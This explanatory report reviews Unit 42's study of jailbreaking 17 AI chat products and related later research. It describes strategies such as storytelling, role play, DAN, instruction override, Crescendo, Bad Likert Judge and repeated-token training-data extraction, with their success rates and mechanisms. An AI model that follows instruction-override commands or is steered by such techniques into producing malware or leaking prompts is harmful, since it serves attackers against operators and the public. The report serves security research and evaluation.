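# Unit 42's 2025 study of jailbreaking popular generative AI web products

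## What did Unit 42 test, and how?

For its February 2025 study, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, Unit 42 tested 17 popular AI chat and writing products and got around the safeguards of every one in at least some attempts. The attempts often produced harmful content such as malicious code, but they seldom revealed a product's hidden instructions and almost never revealed its training data.

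Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that also sells tools for controlling the risks of public AI services at work. The products it tested run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from very large collections of text and generate new text piece by piece. Companies add guardrails, or safeguards against unwanted output, to stop these systems from providing things like instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak is an input or conversation written to make an AI system produce what its guardrails should prevent.

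Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. This is part of alignment, which Unit 42 describes in other work as training a model to behave according to intended values and safety guidelines. Other guardrails are separate from the model, such as content filters that check the user's prompts or the model's responses and block those they class as harmful.

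Unit 42 uses "base model" to mean the language model underneath a product, after alignment training. (Machine-learning researchers often use the same term for a model before any such training.) The product is the web application, which combines the base model with whatever instructions and filters its operator adds. Those instructions are usually in a system prompt, hidden text that the operator places before the user's conversation. Unit 42's *The Risks of Code Assistant LLMs* (September 2025) says the system prompt defines the model's role and ethical boundaries in that application. Two companies' products can respond differently to the same jailbreak even if they are built on the same base model.

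### Why products and not models

Earlier research had mostly tested models. For example, in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 17 jailbreak methods against eight LLMs, using 160 questions from 16 categories of violation. They wanted to compare the methods under equal conditions, so testing models made sense. But such tests leave out whatever a product's operator adds to the model, and Unit 42 wanted to know what happens when an ordinary user types a prompt into a website.

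Other work shows that the product built around a model can matter a good deal. In its article on code assistants, Unit 42 describes an assistant that refused a harmful request in its chat window and then supplied the content through its auto-completion feature. A test of the chat function alone would have missed this. Products also have defences that base models lack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) lists safeguards that include removing information and suspending accounts. A laboratory test of the underlying models would not have involved account suspensions. The testers got past the safeguards on all four platforms with common techniques.

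The other purpose of the 2025 study was to cover a wider range of jailbreak goals. According to Unit 42, existing studies covered either only harmful content or one specific type of leaked information. Unit 42 tested for both on the same products with the same strategies, so readers can compare, for example, how often a technique produces malware with how often it exposes a system prompt.

Unit 42 hypothesized that products would add robust safety measures to the alignment of their base models. This implies that a product would resist jailbreaks better than its base model alone, but Unit 42 reports no parallel tests of the base models. Its success rates therefore reflect all of a product's guardrails together and don't show how much of the protection comes from the operator and how much from the model developer.

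### The 17 products

Unit 42 drew its sample from the Top 50 Gen AI Web Products, a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and focused on products that offer text generation or a chatbot. Its findings are as of 10 November 2024. Unit 42 does not say which edition of the ranking it used. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2024), the third edition, was current on that date. It came out in August 2024 and ranked web products by unique monthly visits. The fourth edition followed in March 2025.

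Just over half of the companies on the August list made tools for generating or editing content, many of them for images, video, music or speech. This probably explains why Unit 42's test of text products covered only 17 of the 50. The rest included ChatGPT, which Moore ranked first by a large margin, the AI search engine Perplexity (third), Claude (fourth), and, in the forties, the education platform Gauth and the bot builder Coze. Unit 42 anonymised the products it tested, so the list shows only what kinds were eligible.

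Unit 42 used traffic to select the 17 products but did not weight the results by it. Each product contributes the same number of attempts, so a rate for the whole sample is an average over products, not users. If the most visited product resisted well and a dozen smaller ones did not, the average would look bad even though most users were on the safer service. The reverse could also happen.

Unit 42 tested each product with its default model, to simulate a typical user's experience. The results may not apply to the other models that many services let users choose, or to later versions, since an operator can replace a default model or tighten a filter without changing anything the user sees.

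### What the attempts were after

Unit 42 calls the aim of a jailbreak its goal. Five of the eight goals concern harmful content, which the study groups together as AI safety violations:

- Self-harm: a response that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it.
- Malware generation: code or instructions for creating malicious software.
- Hateful content: discriminatory or offensive material.
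- Indiscriminate weapons: information on building weapons that threaten public safety.
- Criminal activity: instructions or advice for illegal acts.

The remaining three concern data leakage:

- System prompt leakage: the product reveals its operator's hidden instructions.
- Training data leakage: the model reproduces text from the material on which its developers trained it.
- Leakage of personally identifiable information (PII): the product gives out data that identify a particular person.

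Some of these definitions are much easier to meet than others. "Advice" for an illegal act covers far more than working code does, and a response can be offensive without helping anyone do anything. Successes on different goals are therefore not equally serious, even where the percentages match.

### The eight strategies

Unit 42 took its techniques from existing research and sorted them by the number of exchanges they need. Six are single-turn strategies, which make their attempt in one message:

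- DAN, short for "do anything now", tries to make the model adopt a persona that has none of the usual restrictions.
- Role play gives the model some other character, such as an unethical scientist, for whom harmful content would seem in place.
- Storytelling wraps the harmful request in a piece of fiction.
- Payload smuggling hides the request inside a legitimate-looking one, often by means of encoding, special characters or odd formatting, so that content filters miss it.
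- Instruction override directly commands the model to disregard its earlier instructions and reveal restricted information.
- Repeated token asks for the same word or token (the unit of text that a model processes) over and over, which in the past had caused some models to emit pieces of their training data.

The other two are multi-turn strategies, which unfold over several messages of a conversation:

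- Crescendo opens with a harmless general question and escalates by degrees, each time building on the model's own replies.
- Bad Likert Judge asks the model to rate the harmfulness of responses on a Likert scale, the kind of scale that questionnaires use for agreement and disagreement, and then to write examples that fit the ratings.

These categories overlap. DAN is itself a kind of role play with one particular persona, and a story usually has characters in it. Unit 42 does not explain how it classed prompts that fit two categories. The alt text (the description for readers who cannot see the image) for the study's chart of single-turn results also lists "Persuasion and Manipulation" where the article has instruction override. Persuasion would be a different technique, in which the user argues with the model instead of commanding it. But the article refers to the same chart for the success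 rate of instruction override, so the label is most likely outdated or mistaken rather than a sign of a ninth strategy.

The choice of multi-turn strategies matters more. Unit 42 picked the two it had observed to be most effective but tested a broad range of six single-turn strategies, and it warns that this may bias the comparison between the groups. Some of the six were already known to be in decline.

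Unit 42 describes all eight strategies as well-known and extensively studied, but this is less true of Bad Likert Judge, its own technique, than of the others. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* dates the team's article about it to 31 December 2024, seven weeks after the product findings, which are dated 10 November. Operators therefore had no published account of Bad Likert Judge from Unit 42 to work with at the time of the findings, whereas they had had plenty of time to prepare for DAN.

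### How many attempts

The study's measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

An attempt succeeds if the model provides the restricted output that the prompt asked for. Unit 42 calculates the success rate for each goal by pooling the results from all products and strategies, then dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts at that goal. It calculates the rate for each strategy the same way, pooling across products and goals.

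For each strategy Unit 42 wrote five prompts and replayed each one five times, which gives 25 attempts. The replays are there for a good reason: chat products normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. With 17 products, the arithmetic in the article runs as follows:

- single-turn: 17 products × 6 strategies × 25 attempts = 2,550
- multi-turn: 17 products × 2 strategies × 25 attempts = 850

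Neither line includes the eight goals, and it is unclear from the article whether 2,550 and 850 are totals for the whole study or for each goal. The published percentages show that they are totals for each goal. The multi-turn rate for system prompt leakage is 0.24%, which is two successes in 850. If the 850 attempts had been split evenly across eight goals, each goal would have had about 106, and a single success would have given a rate of 0.9%.

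Dividing the successes on each goal by one total for all goals would not produce Unit 42's rates either. If each attempt had one goal, the rates for different goals would then add up to at most 100%. But the five multi-turn rates for harmful content are all 39.5% or higher, so they add up to at least 197.5%. The single-turn figures are also evidence against a single total. Instruction override has a 9.9% success rate at leaking system prompts, which fits 42 successes in 425 attempts (17 × 25). No other single-turn strategy leaked any, and 42 in 2,550 is 1.6%, the pooled rate that Unit 42 gives.

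So the totals apply to each goal, and the whole study made 27,200 attempts. Unit 42 does not state that number, which is calculated from its published figures.

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Attempts at each goal | 2,550 | 850 | 3,400 |
| Attempts at all eight goals (calculated) | 20,400 | 6,800 | 27,200 |

The number of different prompts is much smaller than the number of attempts. A request for malware cannot also serve as a request for hateful content, so the five prompts per strategy must mean five for each goal, or five templates that the testers adapted to each goal. Either way, that makes 320 prompts (8 strategies × 8 goals × 5), if every product received the same ones. The success rate for one strategy and one goal is therefore based on 425 attempts but only five wordings. A rate of 60% could mean that every wording worked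 three times out of five, or that three wordings always worked and two never did. The published rates do not distinguish these cases, although the difference matters to anyone trying to defend a product.

Unit 42 also ran every strategy against every goal, even when the two were a poor match. For example, the repeated token technique is an unlikely way to produce hateful content, and it never did, but its failures count in full towards the pooled single-turn rate.

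Besides the percentages, Unit 42 gives a table that marks each product and goal with a tick or a cross, separately for single-turn and multi-turn strategies. A tick means that a jailbreak attempt achieved the goal. Apparently, one success is enough, out of 150 single-turn attempts or 50 multi-turn ones. A tick therefore shows that a jailbreak was possible on that product, while only the percentages show how often jailbreaks succeeded across the sample.

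### Testing and judging by hand

Unit 42 entered the prompts and judged the responses by hand. The 17 products offered it only a web page with a text box, which made automated jailbreak tools like those used in earlier studies hard to apply. At one minute each, 27,200 attempts would take one person more than 450 hours, and the 6,800 multi-turn attempts were whole conversations. Unit 42 says the manual work is one reason it used only two multi-turn strategies. It may also be why the study used only five prompts for each combination of strategy and goal.

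A human judge can tell working instructions from a story in which a character merely claims to have them, a distinction that simple automated checks, such as a search for refusal phrases, would miss. But people draw that line in different places, and storytelling and role play are the strategies most likely to produce borderline cases. Unit 42 does not report how many people judged the responses, what written criteria they used beyond the short definitions of the goals, or how often two judges agreed on the same response. A strict judge and a lenient one could have reached noticeably different rates from the same conversations.

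The study is hard to repeat because Unit 42 publishes only some of its prompts and withholds the names of the products and the versions of their default models. Another team could apply the same method to 17 products of its own choosing, but if its jailbreaks succeeded less often, it could not tell whether the products had improved, the prompts were weaker or the judges were stricter.

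## Which strategies produced harmful content most often?

Storytelling and role play, which each need only one message, produced harmful content more often than the other six strategies Unit 42 tested. Yet Unit 42 also concludes that multi-turn strategies are generally more effective than single-turn ones at producing harmful content. The two findings come from the same data and differ only because the second compares group averages.

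As a group, the multi-turn strategies succeeded in 39.5% of attempts at criminal activity and 54.6% of attempts at malware, with the other three kinds of harmful content in between. The single-turn group managed 20.7% and 28.3% on the same two goals. Unit 42 puts the average gap at about 20 percentage points. The rates for individual strategies look quite different:

| Strategy | Type | Success rate on the five harmful-content goals |
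|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | single-turn | 52.1% to 73.9%, depending on the goal |
| Role play | single-turn | 48.5% to 69.9%, depending on the goal |
| Bad Likert Judge | multi-turn | 45.9% on average |
| Crescendo | multi-turn | 43.2% on average |
| DAN | single-turn | 7.5% to 9.2%, depending on the goal |
| Repeated token | single-turn | 0% |

Payload smuggling and instruction override are not in the table because Unit 42's text gives no harmful-content rates for them.

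Both groups did best on malware and worst on criminal activity. This is a little surprising, since the definition of criminal activity is easier to meet. Unit 42 does not explain the difference, but it may come from the particular prompts. There were only five for each strategy and goal, so a few unusually blunt ones about crime could lower the rate.

### Do multi-turn strategies work better?

For malware, storytelling had a success rate of 73.9%, which raised the average for single-turn strategies to 28.3%. Unit 42 made the same number of attempts with each of the six single-turn strategies, so the other five must have averaged about 19%.

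Even that 19% combines very different success rates. Role play succeeded between 48.5% and 69.9% of the time, DAN between 7.5% and 9.2%, and repeated token never. Payload smuggling and instruction override must therefore have averaged between 8% and 20%. So two of the single-turn strategies worked about half the time or more, and the other four mostly failed.

The group average therefore depends heavily on which strategies Unit 42 included. Without the repeated token strategy, the single-turn rate for malware would be 34%, and without DAN as well, it would be about 40%, even though the products would be no worse at resisting an attack in one message.

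The multi-turn group has no such weak strategies because Unit 42 picked only the two it had seen work best. Unit 42 warns of this possible bias when describing its method, but the summary and conclusion give the result without the warning.

A fairer test would compare the two best strategies of each type. Storytelling reached 73.9% on one goal and at least 52.1% on the other four, so it averaged at least 56.5%. By the same reasoning, role play averaged at least 52.8%. Bad Likert Judge averaged 45.9% and Crescendo 43.2%, both lower than storytelling and role play scored on their weakest goals.

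This comparison has its own bias, because the most successful single-turn strategies were chosen after the results were known, whereas Unit 42 chose its two multi-turn strategies beforehand. Chance may therefore have raised the single-turn results a little. Counting attempts, however, favors the multi-turn strategies, since each of their attempts takes several messages. A user could try several storytelling prompts in the time one Crescendo conversation takes.

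Unit 42 may not have tested the two strongest multi-turn strategies. In its *Deceptive Delight*, a multi-turn technique that hides an unsafe topic among harmless ones succeeded within three turns in 65% of 8,000 cases across eight models. Unit 42 left this technique out of the product study and published no figures comparing it with Crescendo, so a different pair of multi-turn strategies might have done better or worse on the products.

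The two multi-turn strategies produced harmful content more often than most of the single-turn strategies, but less often than the two most effective single-turn ones.

### Bad Likert Judge against Crescendo

Unit 42 reports that Bad Likert Judge produced harmful content slightly more often than Crescendo. This result deserves a closer look because Unit 42 developed Bad Likert Judge.

The difference was largest for malware, where Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 56.7% of 425 attempts and Crescendo in 52.5% of another 425. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n attempts each, is:

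margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

With these figures the margin is about 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 4.2-point gap. Pooling all five harmful-content goals gives 2,125 attempts per strategy and reduces the margin to 3.0 points, but it also reduces the gap to 2.7 points.

These margins are also too small. The formula assumes independent attempts, but Unit 42 sent every prompt to every product five times. If a prompt always had the same result on a given product, the 425 attempts would count as only 85 independent ones, and the margin for malware would be about 15 points. The true margin is probably between 6.7 and 15 points. Storytelling's 17.2-point lead over Bad Likert Judge on malware exceeds even the larger margin, although both rates are still based on five wordings.

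The ranking may also depend on how the testers ran the conversations. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn methods, including Crescendo, under equal conditions. The ranking changed substantially when the researchers fixed the number of turns and retries or used a different judge. Unit 42 does not report how many messages or retries it allowed within a conversation, so Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo may not have had equal chances.

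Unit 42 had first tested its technique on six anonymised language models in *Bad Likert Judge*, using 1,440 cases that covered system prompt leakage and seven kinds of harmful content. The team sent each request plainly, then again with the technique, and used another language model to score the responses. That model's scores matched human scores in 85% of cases.

The article's summary gives the average improvement over plain requests as "more than 60%", but the body gives it as "over 75 percentage points". The results for the individual models fit the lower figure. Excluding system prompt leakage, they average to a success rate of about 75% with the technique and 12% without it, an increase of a little over 60 points. The higher figure looks like the success rate with the technique, mistaken for the increase.

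The improvement also varied a good deal between models. One model had such weak guardrails that plain requests already succeeded more than half the time, so the technique could add little. The technique's average success rate was 32% on another model and at least 72% on each of the other five. It clearly worked on most of the models, but the test did not include Crescendo, so we can't tell from it which of the two is stronger.

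### Has DAN become weaker?

The DAN jailbreak worked in fewer than one attempt in ten on every kind of harmful content. Unit 42 calls this a significant decrease, but could not show one because it had no earlier measurement on the same products. It thinks better alignment is the likely cause. This is a conjecture, since a content filter that recognises DAN prompts would produce the same low rate as a better-trained model.

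Earlier research makes a decline in jailbreak success plausible. *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, which used DAN and other techniques. Some had succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, a year before Unit 42's findings, about 71% of the prompts succeeded in less than 10% of attempts. The researchers suspected that an undisclosed safeguard was responsible.

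Unit 42 also found that changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. This suggests that some safeguards respond more to familiar wording than to the idea behind it. Unit 42 took its single-turn prompts from published research, so developers could have already seen them or similar ones. New DAN prompts might have succeeded more often.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed conversations in which people tried to jailbreak a model, often by combining several techniques. DAN was the most effective of the combined strategies, with a success rate of 31.8% excluding one unusually easy task. The remaining tasks included getting the model to reveal a secret word and a system prompt, as well as to produce harmful content, so the rate is not directly comparable with Unit 42's.

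Ready-made DAN prompts seem to have little effect on the best-defended recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested fixed templates that included DAN-style role play, encoded text and split-up requests. Across 46,956 attempts on each of two Anthropic models, the templates succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Franco does not give a separate rate for DAN, but these overall rates are too low for it to have been high.

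### Later comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Cisco, which sells AI security products, has since compared the two types of attack on a larger scale. It tested models without the instructions and filters that operators add to products.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On average, single-turn attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against all eight models. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

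The picture was less uniform when Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Most models again did worse over several turns, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
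| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Even if each conversation counted only once, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be about 9 points, well below its 22-point gap.

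The Nova results show that multi-turn attacks are not stronger than single-turn attacks on every model, and a pooled rate like Unit 42's can hide such exceptions. Every model still failed some multi-turn attacks, and Cisco's summary of the two reports describes multi-turn vulnerability as "a structural property of the current frontier".

Cisco's comparison also shares a weakness with Unit 42's. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for their high success rates, and they do not report matching the single-turn and multi-turn attacks request by request, so part of any gap may reflect which attacks went into each set. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. The researchers generated single-turn prompts for the same harmful requests they used in multi-turn conversations, and the conversations succeeded more often. This is better evidence for a multi-turn advantage than the averages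 in Unit 42's study.

The advantage of multi-turn attacks can still come from a single technique. In *APort Vault* (2026), attackers tried to make AI agents transfer money without permission. Attacks using forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other kinds of attack gained almost nothing from extra turns. The researchers advise reporting results by technique. That advice also applies to studies of chat products, but the results don't, because the setting is too different.

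Cisco's results give little support to any fixed ranking of techniques. Among the eight open-weight models, five multi-turn techniques had average success rates within about four percentage points of one another, with role play lowest. Among the 15 closed models, role play was highest at 29.89% and Crescendo lowest at 20.04%. Cisco's role play used a persona adopted over several turns, while Unit 42's used a single turn. For each technique, success rates on the most and least vulnerable closed models differed by about 80 points or more, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of technique.

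### Results on newer models

Fiction remained effective in single-turn attacks after Unit 42's study. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in short stories and reported an average success rate of 71.3% across 26 models. Rates ranged from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the least resistant model. One table gives the same 71.3% as the result for the ten best-performing prompts, so the average may leave out weaker stories.

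Most of the companies in Cisco's 2026 test have since released newer models. Franco tested three of these newer models, all from Anthropic, with 7,826 harmful requests. One method rewrote each request once, using persuasion, without access to the model's response. Another used an attacking model to try many versions and kept those that came closest to succeeding. Franco counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

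| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Like a multi-turn conversation, repeated search lets the attacker learn from each response. This helped a great deal against Fable 5 but very little against Fable 5.1. More than half of the search's successes against both Fable models came at its first step. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the exact size of the change between versions is uncertain.

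Single-turn and multi-turn results also diverged in Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It responded badly to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

Companies' models still differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components from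 public forums and code repositories, so attackers did not need a new strategy for the weaker models.

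## Did the products leak system prompts, training data or personal data?

Some products revealed what the testers took to be system prompts, one reproduced text from a web page, and none gave out personal data. Only three of the eight strategies leaked anything. The counts in this table are calculated from Unit 42's published rates, based on 425 attempts for each strategy and goal.

| Goal | Strategy that worked | Successes (calculated) | Rate for that strategy | Pooled rate |
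|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instruction override | 42 of 425 | 9.9% | 1.6% (six single-turn strategies) |
| System prompt | Bad Likert Judge | 2 of 425 | 0.5% | 0.24% (two multi-turn strategies) |
| Training data | Repeated token | 10 of 425 | 2.4% | 0.4% (six single-turn strategies) |
| Personal data | None | 0 | 0% | 0% |

### Whom a leak can harm

A leaked system prompt mainly affects the product's operator. Many operators build on a language model that competitors can also use, so the prompt may be the most valuable thing they own. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that anyone with the prompt can largely copy the product. According to Palo Alto Networks, a leaked prompt can also reveal an application's guardrails, which would help anyone planning a jailbreak.

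OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret. It says the real danger is what operators put in the prompt, such as passwords or rules that no other software enforces. If a bank sets its chatbot's transfer limit only in the prompt, the bank has a problem whether or not the prompt leaks. Unit 42 does not describe what the leaked prompts contained, so it is hard to judge how much harm the leaks could have done.

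Tests for leaked training data can matter to copyright owners, because courts are considering whether a model that can reproduce a book contains an unlawful copy of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a German ruling, then under appeal, that both the memorised text and the output can infringe copyright. In two US cases, judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

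Leaked personal data can harm people who have never used the product. It can also be training data, since models are trained on web pages that contain names, addresses and telephone numbers.

### System prompts

Instruction override, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, was the only single-turn strategy that revealed system prompts. The pooled success rate of 1.6% is its 42 successes divided by the attempts with all six strategies. This rate understates the risk, because anyone who wanted a system prompt would use the strategy that works.

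The 9.9% figure is an average over 17 products. Each product received 25 attempts with this strategy, so the 42 successes came from at least two products and possibly many more. Unit 42 does not say whether all 17 products had a system prompt to leak.

A bigger difficulty is that a model asked for its hidden instructions can produce fake ones. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted each prompt many times with differently worded requests, because results that agree are less likely to be fake. When they tested this on prompts they already knew, more than 90% of the extractions their method rated as reliable were correct for most models. For commercial products, they call verification "generally impossible" because most operators keep their prompts private.

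Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, which allows a partial check of a revealed prompt. A revealed prompt that differs could still be real, because many chats, including those with web search turned on, use versions that the company does not publish.

Unit 42 reports only that its testers checked the responses by hand. It sent each prompt to each product five times but does not say whether it compared the responses. Some of the 42 successes may therefore be fabricated. The result for Bad Likert Judge is even less certain, because two convincing fabrications would be enough to produce it.

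*Just Ask*, a later study by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports far more success, with system prompts recovered from all 41 commercial models tested. The researchers also compared a prompt recovered from one part of Anthropic's coding product with text from the software itself, and the two were very close in meaning. For the 41 models, however, they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed. They reached these models through a programming interface, where a model may have no operator's prompt to reveal, and about a quarter of the models named the wrong developer. Some of the recovered prompts may therefore be inventions that the models repeated consistently.

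### The training data from App14

Unit 42 obtained training data only with the repeated token strategy, and only from a product it calls App14. The published rate of 2.4% is an average across all 17 products and corresponds to about 10 of 425 attempts. App14 received 25 of those attempts, so its own rate was roughly 40%. Unit 42 does not state the 40% figure, which is calculated from its published rate.

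In Unit 42's example, the model repeated one letter several thousand times and then began to output the content of a web page and a link. The testers followed the link to a page about strings, or sequences of characters in a computer program, on the educational site MathPlanet. They concluded that the model's training data had included this page.

The match is good evidence that the model did not invent the text, but the text may not have come from its training data. Some chat products can search the web, and a search could also have returned a page with a working link. The alt text for Unit 42's screenshot describes instructions for printing a letter 10,000 times in Python, which is close to what the testers asked the model to do. But a search would not explain why the model first repeated the letter thousands of times. Unit 42 does not say whether App14 had web access, and nobody else can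 check because the product is anonymous.

The length of the match also matters. Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words, before they call a passage memorised (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). A capable model can produce shorter matches just by predicting likely words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*) measured this by having a model continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens. It exactly matched passages it had never seen about 24% as often as passages from its training data.

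Unit 42 does not report how long the match was or whether it traced all ten outputs to a source. A match of several paragraphs would be strong evidence of memorisation if App14 had no web access, but a match of a few lines of common Python code would prove very little. The MathPlanet page is public, so this leak exposed no secret, but the same failure could release private text.

### Where the repeated token strategy came from

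In April 2023, researchers at the file-storage company Dropbox noticed that long repeated sequences could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and produce irrelevant text. They first thought the models had made the text up, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that some of it was memorised training data. They spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model used in ChatGPT, and extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked the output against nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

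OpenAI began blocking prompts that repeated a single token. Breitenbach and Wood found that repeating a longer sequence still extracted training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including a passage of the Bible from GPT-4. Their GPT-3.5 example matched a software manual for more than 100 tokens in total, spread over four sentences. The longest match was 43 tokens, short of the 50-token standard, but four close matches from one page are unlikely to be a coincidence. Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January OpenAI was also blocking prompts that repeated longer sequences.

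This was more than nine months before Unit 42's findings. Unit 42 says the technique no longer works on most of the products, which implies that it once did. But Nasr and colleagues found that their attack worked on only one of the commercial models they tested, so it may never have worked on many of the 17 products. On products that used OpenAI's models, a filter may have blocked the attack without removing the memorised text from the model.

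### Why repetition can release memorised text

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to how a model handles the beginning of a text. To process a token, the model draws on the tokens before it and gives some more weight than others. This weighting is called attention. The first token normally receives far more attention than the rest, which seems to help the model write fluently.

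The model has to identify the first token before it can treat it differently. In the model the researchers studied most closely, the first layer identifies this token by detecting that no others come before it. One or two neurons, the network's small computing units, then amplify the token's signal.

A long run of identical tokens disrupts this process. Attention works like a weighted average, and averaging identical items gives the same result as a single item. As the run grows, the words before it count for less, and the model's representation of the last repeated token approaches that of a token on its own. The model then treats each repeated token as if it began a new text, and its output drifts from the task. In four openly available models, this took between 450 and 4,000 repetitions. When the researchers edited one of the responsible neurons so that repetition no longer activated it,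 the drift stopped in their examples, and scores on standard tests barely changed.

This explains why the model abandons the task but not why it starts outputting training text. Nasr and colleagues had suggested that repetition acts like the marker between documents in training data. The model would then start a new document, as it did before it was trained as an assistant, and some of that text would be memorised. The later findings about the first token fit this idea, but Yona and colleagues say that how training data leaks "remains unclear". Their main example of a leak was a paraphrase of a web page, which is weaker evidence than an exact copy. They also triggered the failure without exact repetition, so a filter that looks only for repeated tokens would not catch every case.

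### Personal data

Unit 42 obtained no personal data from any product in 3,400 attempts. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, which here is about 0.09%. If the five replays of each prompt count as one trial, the limit rises to about 0.44%. Both limits apply only to these prompts on these products.

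By contrast, 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs that Nasr and colleagues examined contained personal data that also appeared in their collection of web text. App14 may have leaked too little text for any personal data to appear. If each of ten leaked passages had a 16.9% chance of containing personal data, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of them did.

### Did the models have robust protections?

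Unit 42's results do not support its broad claim that current models have "robust protections against data leakage attacks", which it bases on the low rates for training data and personal data. Researchers developed only one of the eight strategies, repeated token, into a method of extracting training data. Storytelling may lead a model to write malware, but there is little reason to expect it to make the model recite a particular web page. So only 425 of the 3,400 attempts to extract training data used a suitable technique, and OpenAI had already blocked that well-known technique.

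An extraction attempt can also fail when the model has memorised the text. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 memorised passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had reproduced during their attack and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation completed 75%. The conversational tuning had apparently made the text harder to extract without removing it.

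Cooper and colleagues likewise warn that failing to extract a text is no evidence that the model has not memorised it. They add that some memorised passages are so unlikely to appear in the output that no realistic number of attempts would produce them. A model can therefore contain memorised text that poses little practical risk of a leak. Unit 42's results are evidence that a user who tries familiar jailbreaks will rarely obtain training data, but they do not establish that the products robustly protect it.

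Later studies obtained far more text from commercial models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They did not need a jailbreak for Gemini or Grok. Most of their experiments, however, yielded 10% or less of a book.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after extra training on other books. Cooper, who also worked on the Harry Potter study, considers that figure invalid because it counts matches of only five words. However, Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of hundreds of words, are genuine. Users of a chat website cannot retrain the model, so these results are less relevant to the products in Unit 42's study.

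Unit 42 cautions that products using "older or private LLMs" might still leak. It bases this guess on App14, whose model it does not identify. The Harry Potter results came from models that leading companies offered in 2025, so the risk is not limited to old or obscure models.

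## Which products held up better, and did their own safeguards help?

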